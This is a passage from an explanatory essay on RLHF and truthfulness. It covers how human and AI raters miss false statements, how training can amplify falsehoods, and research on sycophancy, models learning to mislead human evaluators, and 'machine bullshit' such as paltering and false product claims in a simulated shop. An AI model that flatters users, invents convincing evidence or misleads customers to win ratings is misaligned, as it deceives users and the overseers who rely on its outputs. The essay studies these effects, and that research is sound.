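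With LaMDA's formula, a developer can see whether a reply scores poorly because it makes no sense or because it is dull, and can change the weights. A reward gap of 1.1, by contrast, could reflect accuracy, length, tone or a mixture, because raters combine these before anything is recorded. Raters can also reject all of LaMDA's candidates as not sensible, whereas raters forced to choose between two false replies must still pick one. Lambert describes early work in which raters used an eight-point scale to record how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, but the developers reduced this to a simple choice before training the reward model.

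Comparisons have advantages. People find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one, and raters can reward qualities that nobody thought to name. A rater who sees two conflicting answers may also realise that one of them is false. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If chance would produce 50% agreement, that corresponds to an alpha of about 0.45, close to the 0.42 for Meena's sensibleness ratings.

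LaMDA's properties included truth only as one item in the definition of sensibleness. Switching from separate ratings to comparisons therefore made a measure of truth harder to add, but did not remove a working one. Two public Nvidia datasets, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), illustrate the two methods. In HelpSteer2, people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. In the larger HelpSteer3, they gave each pair of replies one preference score from −3 to 3.

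### Human raters, AI judges and automatic checks in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are still in use, but outsiders can't tell how much they contribute to the leading models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Lambert calls RLHF just one part of modern training and says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and says it also trains the models toward the values in a written constitution.

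Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, replaces many human comparisons with AI ones. A language model reads two replies and a written principle, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Lambert's example questions include whether the answer is truthful. The model can apply this test to every pair, but its choice depends on the information it has learned.

Cost is a strong reason to use AI judges. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human judgments as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but more biased. For truthfulness, bias matters more than noise, because averaging doesn't remove it. But human raters are biased too, and Lambert lists long replies and agreement with the user among the things that preference data tends to favour.

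Nvidia's models show how human and AI judgments can be combined. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a language model as a judge, rewarding it for matching human rankings and helpfulness scores. This judge then provided rewards for the dialogue model. Nvidia cites research finding that such judges handle unfamiliar replies better than Bradley-Terry reward models, which makes them harder to exploit. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of the same kind, rather than a human, compared every pair of replies that the model produced to a request, using what it had learned from human preferences.

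The pairs don't always come from human comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia also generated pairs in which a stronger model gave a deliberately bad reply and a weaker model gave a good one. One way to get the bad reply was to ask the stronger model a slightly different question. This teaches the reward model to detect fluent answers that are off topic, but doesn't directly teach it to detect false claims in relevant answers.

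Automatic checks have taken over much of the training for mathematics and code. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through a long stage of training with such checks. According to Lambert, its final stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. By June 2026, the boundaries between methods had become less clear. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning "with verifiable reward" that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. The term therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a program checked every reply against a known answer.

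For requests without one right answer, developers increasingly use **rubrics**, lists of criteria for a good reply. An AI judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Human preferences can still shape the criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics and receives a reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

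Rubrics, like LaMDA's ratings, list specific properties that an overall preference hides, but rubric criteria can differ for every request. These criteria can include accuracy. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted yes-or-no judgments, such as "accuracy of information: yes", from people's written feedback. Reward models trained on these judgments could outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data.

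A rubric's effect on truthfulness depends on who writes it and what they include. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include listing exactly five artifacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and conveying intrigue. One lower-priority criterion requires information to be communicated "clearly and accurately", but none requires that the artifacts exist.

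## Do raters notice false statements?

If a rater accepts the invented goldfish experiment in Bergen, the remedy depends on the reason. The rater may be unable to tell that the experiment never happened, in which case more knowledgeable raters would help. The instructions may not have mentioned truth, so the rater was judging something else and different questions would help. Or the rater may have had too little time or no way to look it up, in which case more time and a search engine would help.

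### What lowers an overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall quality scores with separate checks for errors. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from human writers. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as factual errors, repetition, or refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers told this group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

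They then fitted a regression that predicted a text's overall score from its error marks. Refusals lowered the expected score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request also lowered it, but by much less. This suggests that raters might penalize a model for saying "I don't know", but it is not conclusive. The refused requests were reasonable, such as summarizing an article, so declining them was usually unhelpful rather than honest.

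Errors that nobody could find can't fully explain the low weight on factual errors, because the regression counted errors that the second group had marked. The first group, who hadn't been asked to look for errors, gave those texts fairly good scores anyway. Asking people to look for mistakes changes what they reward. When Hosking and colleagues had the second group give overall scores too, those scores followed the error marks more closely than the first group's did for almost every type of error.

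Raters still don't judge truth separately from everything else, however. As a check on attention, the researchers included some texts that answered a different request. They had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate summary of the wrong article should have counted as accurate, but workers marked these texts as factually wrong more often. If a bad impression leads people to see errors that aren't there, a good impression may lead them to overlook real ones.

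### Confident errors

A second experiment tested whether a text's style affects how often raters mark errors. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts, telling the models to write in a cautious or authoritative tone, to use simple or complex language, or giving them no style instruction. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the three researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of texts marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

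| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. Even if every text the workers marked did contain an error, they caught only about a tenth of the faulty authoritative texts and a fifth of the faulty texts written without a tone instruction. They could have caught more than half of the faulty cautious texts.

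Under Meena's two questions, a model scores better by inventing an answer if raters catch fewer than half of all inventions. The workers here caught well under half of the errors in ordinary and authoritative text. The comparison is rough, because one wrong detail in a product description is easier to miss than a wholly invented answer to a short question. But these workers had an advantage over Meena's raters, because they were asked specifically about factual errors and told to look facts up.

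The researchers' own figures are less reliable than they look. The 300 texts were split among five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. Two texts can't explain the much larger gap between their figures and the crowd's, but it isn't safe to conclude that an authoritative tone made the models less accurate.

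Texts that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, since the models differed in many other ways. At the other extreme, the larger of two Cohere models sounded less assertive at the same rated quality, so raters don't require a confident tone.

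All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer factual errors, but the experiment is mainly about how people read, and the remaining errors are probably no easier to notice. Training on ratings may even make them harder to notice.

### Flute yoga and other planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the texts, so unlike Hosking and colleagues, they knew in advance which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct and others had factual or language mistakes, and they were about 50 or 100 words long. Wu and Aji then edited by hand any answers that didn't follow their instructions.

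The major errors were obvious. One answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged 5,280 comparisons. For each one, they saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie, and they had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Another 20 "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

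Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A tie counts as half a win. The answers in the table are about 100 words long unless marked as short.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
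| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

A correct answer had an expected score of only 59% against one with several major errors when crowd workers judged them, compared with 83% when experts did. The crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one, by 58% to 42%, while the experts preferred the short correct answer.

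An inability to recognize false statements doesn't explain the crowd workers' ratings well. People don't need special knowledge to doubt flute yoga, and the experts did much better under the same instructions. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers may have spent far less, and their frequent ties suggest that many did not read closely. But the experts' ratings come from a small sample, and the groups differed in education as well as in care.

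Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The experts then distinguished true from false answers well, but the crowd workers still hardly did. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers' judgments gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which means they would favor the correct answer only about half the time. So asking raters about truth is not enough if they put little effort into judging it.

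GPT-4 was much harsher on major errors than the crowd workers were, but it still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Sometimes it even preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, despite having detected errors.

### Imitating a good answer

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same weakness while testing whether a small model could catch up with ChatGPT by learning from its replies. They trained base models, including Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

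The researchers were surprised by how good the replies looked, and ran tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterward. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's lists, summaries and typical length, and GPT-4 judged that nearly all of their replies had an authoritative tone, up from 57% for LLaMA. In one example, an imitation model explained two machine learning methods in the same layout as ChatGPT's answer, but the explanation was completely wrong.

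The fall from 20 to 15 may overstate any loss of knowledge, because the test requires exact short answers and the models had learned to write conversationally. The safer conclusion is that their knowledge didn't improve. The researchers also didn't check the facts in the replies that workers rated, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the workers missed. It does show that a model can come close to ChatGPT in crowd ratings while remaining far behind it in factual knowledge, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought the model had nearly caught up.

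### When the user is wrong

A falsehood may be especially hard to reject when it agrees with what the user has just said. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in Anthropic's data on which replies crowd workers found more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

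P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>23</sub>φ<sub>23</sub>)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's estimated weight, and σ is the same function as in direct preference optimization. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

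Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Replies that GPT-4 judged more truthful were also more likely to be preferred. Raters therefore rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, and a reward model trained on their choices would have to trade one off against the other.

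The researchers then tested this conflict directly with 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One reply corrects the user and explains why the belief is wrong. The other agrees with the user and is meant to be convincing. To produce it, the researchers told a model to deceive the reader, generated 4,096 versions, and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers compared each pair of replies. They were not the users who held the belief, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere.

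The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the deceptive reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came with no explanation, such as "I don't think that's right", the deceptive reply scored higher 95% of the time.

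This experiment is close to a worst case, since ordinary replies aren't the best of thousands of attempts at deception. It also measures difficulty indirectly, by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, and the researchers admit that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true. Still, it is the best evidence that raters sometimes cannot tell when a statement is false. The raters had only two well-written arguments to go on, and they did worse on harder questions.

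More recent work suggests that ordinary preference data favors agreement less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to examine three datasets: the same Anthropic data; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four replies. The grader judged whether a user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. Its judgments matched those of humans on about 92% of test cases.

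The preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of Anthropic's pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases agreement was appropriate because the user was right, but the datasets differed where it wasn't. For example, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

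Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. That is fair, but the argument against quality ratings still holds if raters fail to reject false agreement, even if they don't prefer it.

The same data is less reassuring about wrong agreement with the user. In 8.8% of Anthropic's pairs, only the preferred reply wrongly agreed, and in 6.4% only the rejected reply did. So when exactly one reply wrongly agreed, raters chose it 58% of the time. The figure is 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. If the Anthropic choices depended on nothing else, a reward model would learn to score wrong agreement about 0.3 higher. But the replies also differed in length, tone and much else, and the category covers moral claims and users' views of themselves as well as facts. Still, raters who noticed wrong agreement and cared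 about it would have chosen the other reply far more often.

People may be even less critical when a reply is about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how people react to sycophantic replies in hypothetical scenarios. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 0.63 points higher than that of replies that did not side with them, from a baseline of about 4.9. Their trust in the AI's performance was 0.46 points higher, and their trust in its morals 0.59 points higher. They were also much more convinced that they were in the right (by 2.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 1.34 points).

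These scenarios have no answer key, so the results don't measure how often people miss factual errors. The results still matter because developers can also collect ratings from users. Unlike paid raters, these users have a stake in the answer, and those who like being told they are right are poor judges of whether their view is correct.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't reflect a stable view. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

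To measure the effect on group decisions, the researchers used a dataset of harm ratings. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's ratings, and simulated majority votes among five people. Dropping the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. That half also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so including them biased the results toward lower harm ratings.

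An appendix reports that 17 requests changed verdict when only the consistent raters were included and 11 when only the inconsistent ones were, but it does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The measure of consistency is debatable, because requests on one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones will give more varied ratings within the topic, and may be classed as inconsistent.

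The study concerns harm rather than truth, and raters can be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always believes that goldfish forget after three seconds is consistent but wrong. Still, the examples of people contradicting themselves suggest that raters miss some falsehoods because they enter a number just to complete the form, without judging whether the statement is true. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out such raters in advance.

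### Crowds that judge only truth

Crowd workers are better at noticing false statements when judging truth is their only task. *In Crowd Veritas*, a doctoral thesis by Soprano (2023), reports that thousands of judgments from non-experts often agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. The workers judged individual statements, many of them by politicians, and could search for evidence. In one series of tasks about COVID-19, they also had to justify their judgments in writing. The quality of their judgments improved with experience.

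Most of the earlier studies that Soprano reviews reached similar conclusions. La Barbera and colleagues found high agreement between experts and crowd workers when they combined several workers' judgments of each statement. Maddalena and colleagues compared the two groups on 20 documents about vaccines and found high but incomplete agreement, with the experts more critical. One exception is Zubiaga and Ji, who found that crowd workers had difficulty judging the truth of tweets about disasters, for which reliable reports may not yet exist.

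Some of this agreement may come from workers looking up the answer. The political statements came from PolitiFact, an American site that had already published verdicts on them, and most workers in La Barbera and colleagues' study seem to have consulted that site. Raters can't look up a published verdict on a sentence that a model has just made up. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary people can often use reliable information to judge whether a statement is true, if that information is available and they look for it.

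### Ability, instructions or time

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were also asked about facts and allowed to search, but one difference is that they had more to check. While a fact-checking worker deals with one statement at a time, they had to read a request and two replies, each of which could make many claims, and look for several other kinds of error.

Workers received £0.60 for each pair of replies they checked, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is too little time to properly verify the claims in two product descriptions or news summaries, and with pay set per pair, checking a fact reduced a worker's hourly earnings.

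Lack of time and effort is therefore the main reason raters miss false statements, at least those a careful person could find. The instructions also matter, since raters who were asked about errors gave them more weight in their overall scores. But Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely distinguished true statements from false ones even when asked about accuracy. None of these experiments varied only the time available while keeping the raters and replies the same, so the size of each effect is unknown.

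Raters' inability to recognize false statements is probably a smaller problem for general questions than for specialist subjects. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that the crowd missed, and Wu and Aji's experts did so without specialist training. But most of the tasks deliberately avoided difficult subjects. Gudibande and colleagues removed programming requests because crowd workers could not review them reliably, and Wu and Aji removed both mathematics and programming. On such questions, even a rater with plenty of time might have only the answer's tone to judge by.

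The first step of the argument against quality ratings therefore holds for the way companies have usually collected them, with non-specialists quickly comparing whole replies and saying which is better. Raters could catch more false statements if they had time to check, but this would cost more. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of replies. Ten minutes of checking per pair, at £13 an hour, would cost about seven times as much.

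## Does training amplify what raters miss?

Training favours some replies over others, so whether it makes false replies more common depends on how they score compared with the model's other replies. Raters who miss false statements therefore don't necessarily teach a model to make more of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training makes a behaviour more common.

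### The amplification theorem

The theorem concerns the ideal result of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight, *w* = exp(*r*/β), before rescaling. Here *r* is the reward, and a smaller β means stronger training. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this constant.)

Let *g* measure some behaviour in a reply. For example, *g* could be 1 if the reply is false and 0 if it isn't. The theorem gives the effect of training on the average of *g*:

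average *g* after training − average *g* before training = Cov(*g*, *w*) / average *w*

The covariance, Cov(*g*, *w*), is the average of *g* × *w* minus the product of the averages of *g* and *w*. It is positive if *g* and *w* tend to be high together. All the averages on the right are over the starting model's replies to the same request. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among those replies.

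Training multiplies each reply's probability by *w* and divides it by the average *w*, so the new average of *g* is the average of *g* × *w* divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the old average of *g* gives the change in the average, which equals the covariance of *g* and *w* divided by the average of *w*. Similarly, a survey that counts some people more than once will overstate the share of smokers if it counts smokers more often than the average person.

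To explain sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues use *g* to record whether a reply endorses a user's false belief. But their proof only requires *g* to stay within fixed limits, so it applies equally if *g* records whether a reply contains a false statement, is long or uses bullet points.

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as stating a falsehood, the formula becomes:

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*W*<sub>false</sub> − *W*<sub>other</sub>) / *W*

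Here *p* is the share of false replies before training, and *W*<sub>false</sub>, *W*<sub>other</sub> and *W* are the average weights of false replies, the remaining replies and all replies, respectively. If the starting model almost never gets a question wrong, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and training has few false replies to amplify.

### Falsehoods can rise or fall

Suppose 30% of a model's replies are false and the rest are true. The reward *r* is 1 if raters mark a reply as good and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. The weight is then e<sup>2*r*</sup>, which is 7.39 for a reply marked as good and 1 for any other. Raters mark 70% of the true replies as good, so the average weight of a true reply is 0.7 × 7.39 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.47. The table shows the results when raters mark different shares of the false replies as good.

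| Share of false replies that raters mark as good | Average weight of a false reply | Falsehoods after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.11 | 32.4% |
| 70% | 5.47 | 30.0% |
| 40% | 3.56 | 21.8% |

In the middle row, raters accept most of the falsehoods, but training doesn't make falsehoods more common because raters accept true replies at the same rate. Training on quality ratings therefore increases falsehoods only if raters rate a model's false replies higher than its other replies.

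Training could increase the false statements that raters miss if raters penalize admissions of ignorance. Suppose 30% of replies are false, 40% are true and 30% are "I don't know". Raters can't tell the true answers from the false ones and mark 70% of each as good, but only 40% of the admissions. Training then cuts "I don't know" to 21.8% of replies and raises true answers to 44.7% and false ones to 33.5%, even though raters don't prefer false answers to true ones.

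Raters' preference for agreement could also lead training to amplify errors. In Anthropic's preference data, when exactly one of two replies wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose that reply 58% of the time. If nothing else affected their choices and β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, were 1, training would raise a 30% rate of wrong agreement to about 37%.

### Strong training and the best of N

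When training is gentle, a behaviour changes by approximately Cov(*g*, *r*)/β, so falsehoods become more common if they receive a higher average reward than other replies. When training is stronger, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

Shapira and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, which also works with the roles swapped. Suppose every true reply gets a reward of 1, while nine out of ten false replies get 0 and the tenth gets 3. False replies score much worse on average. With β = 2, training cuts them from 30% of replies to 26%. With β = 0.5, it raises them to 71%, and nearly all of these are the kind that scored 3. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect false replies to become less common in both cases.

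Averages can also be misleading when reward models learn from comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten false replies each beat true ones 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Raters then choose the false reply in 54% of comparisons. But a Bradley-Terry reward model that matches these choices gives false replies a slightly lower average reward than true ones, because it has to give the tenth reply a very low reward to match its 99% loss rate.

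Developers can also leave the model as it is and send the user the highest-scoring of *N* candidate replies, as Google did with LaMDA. The change in the behaviour is then

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*<sup>*N*−1</sup>)

where *U* is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. A candidate wins if none of its *N* − 1 rivals scores higher, which has probability *U*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, and any of the *N* candidates could be the winner. The proof assumes that there are no ties.

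Suppose 10% of a model's replies are false, and those replies get the highest scores. If the model generates 16 replies and the highest-scoring one is chosen, that reply is false 81% of the time, because it is false whenever at least one of the 16 is. If the false replies get the lowest scores instead, the chosen reply is practically never false.

### How often the reward favours a false belief

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. In one of their requests, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each request, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

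Corrections usually had the higher average score, but the agreeing replies did for roughly 30–40% of requests. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each of the same requests and picked the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on requests where the agreeing replies had scored higher in the first test, and less common where corrections had.

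The change in direction is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content, and reward models may score an encouraging tone higher. Some requests also contain no misconception, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

In principle, developers can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward of each reply that agrees with a false belief. They can do the same for false statements, with a penalty of β × ln(*W*<sub>false</sub>/*W*<sub>other</sub>), which is only 0.055 in the example where raters mark 80% of false replies as good. But this requires a reliable way to identify false replies, and the penalty is needed because raters don't have one.

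### Errors that become harder to spot

Training can also change which falsehoods a model produces. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the errors that remain after training are harder for people to detect. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct for both tasks.

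The reading model had two versions, each trained with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the reading answers within three minutes, with the passage available. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted an output (approval) and how often they accepted a wrong one (the false positive rate).

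| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The increases in false positives, listed in the paper's summary as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs.

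The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the outputs produced after training. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the errors had changed. Both versions of the model that answered reading questions invented evidence, but after training the inventions were more convincing and the arguments more consistent. The later programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One evaluator mistook a later program for a correct one even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program passed 58%, and its mistake was easy to find.

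The amplification theorem predicts this pattern even when raters are fairly good at their job. Let *g* be 1 if a reply is false and raters accept it, and 0 otherwise. All such replies get the highest reward, so training makes them more common. In the example where raters accept 40% of falsehoods, total falsehoods fall from 30% to 21.8% of replies, but accepted falsehoods rise from 12% to 18%. If later evaluators judge as the original raters did, their false positive rate rises from 40% to 83%, because training has removed mostly errors that raters can catch.

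### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which left out the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. When they reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

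They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so missing text doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

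The original researchers replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. This is a reasonable experiment, but its results are less informative about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper didn't mention these choices.

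The critique shows that the same type of training can greatly improve accuracy when the reward model and the trained model have the information they need. But the critics reran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they don't know how convincing their model's wrong answers were. For programming, they found that about a third of problem descriptions were cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

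Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments became generally unconvincing because the training did not reward good explanations. This comparison supports their view that imperfect rewards made the errors more persuasive, whatever the experiment's other faults.

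### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it and cares only about the effect on the listener. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied the idea to language models by measuring how closely a model's statements follow its internal beliefs:

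Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and statement|

"Belief" here is the probability the model gives to a claim in a multiple-choice question, and "statement" is whether it tells the user the claim is true. If the model says the same thing regardless of its belief, the index is close to 1. The index is near 0 if the model is consistently honest or consistently lies, because in both cases its statements depend on its belief.

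The main test is a simulated online shop. The assistant can see a table of each product's features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training them for customer satisfaction.

When the table didn't show whether a product had the feature, one of these models claimed that it did in 84.5% of replies, up from 20.9%. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model's statements followed its beliefs less closely, though the beliefs had not become much less accurate.

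An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading language:

- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Empty rhetoric sounds appealing but tells the customer nothing.

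After training, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. These increases are probably in percentage points. Paltering also did the most harm to customers' choices after training. Counting false statements would not detect it, because each sentence in a paltering reply can be true.

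The ratings came from a language model, although the paper describes the training as learning from human feedback. The trained models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), which used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate both the customer and the judge. The results therefore show what happens when a model trains on ratings from a judge that can't check its claims, but not how often human raters behave like that judge.

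The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Each form of misleading language rose by about 8 to 10 points in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. The labels are also uncertain, because people who classified the same kinds of language agreed at rates barely above chance (alphas of 0.03 to 0.18), although the AI judge matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases.

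The earlier study provides better evidence about the cause, because it varied what the simulated customer knew when rating the assistant. When the customer gave a rating right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the customer first learned whether the product met the requirement, satisfaction and real value rose together. Asked for an 8K television when none was available, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products qualified, while the model trained on later ratings said that none did.

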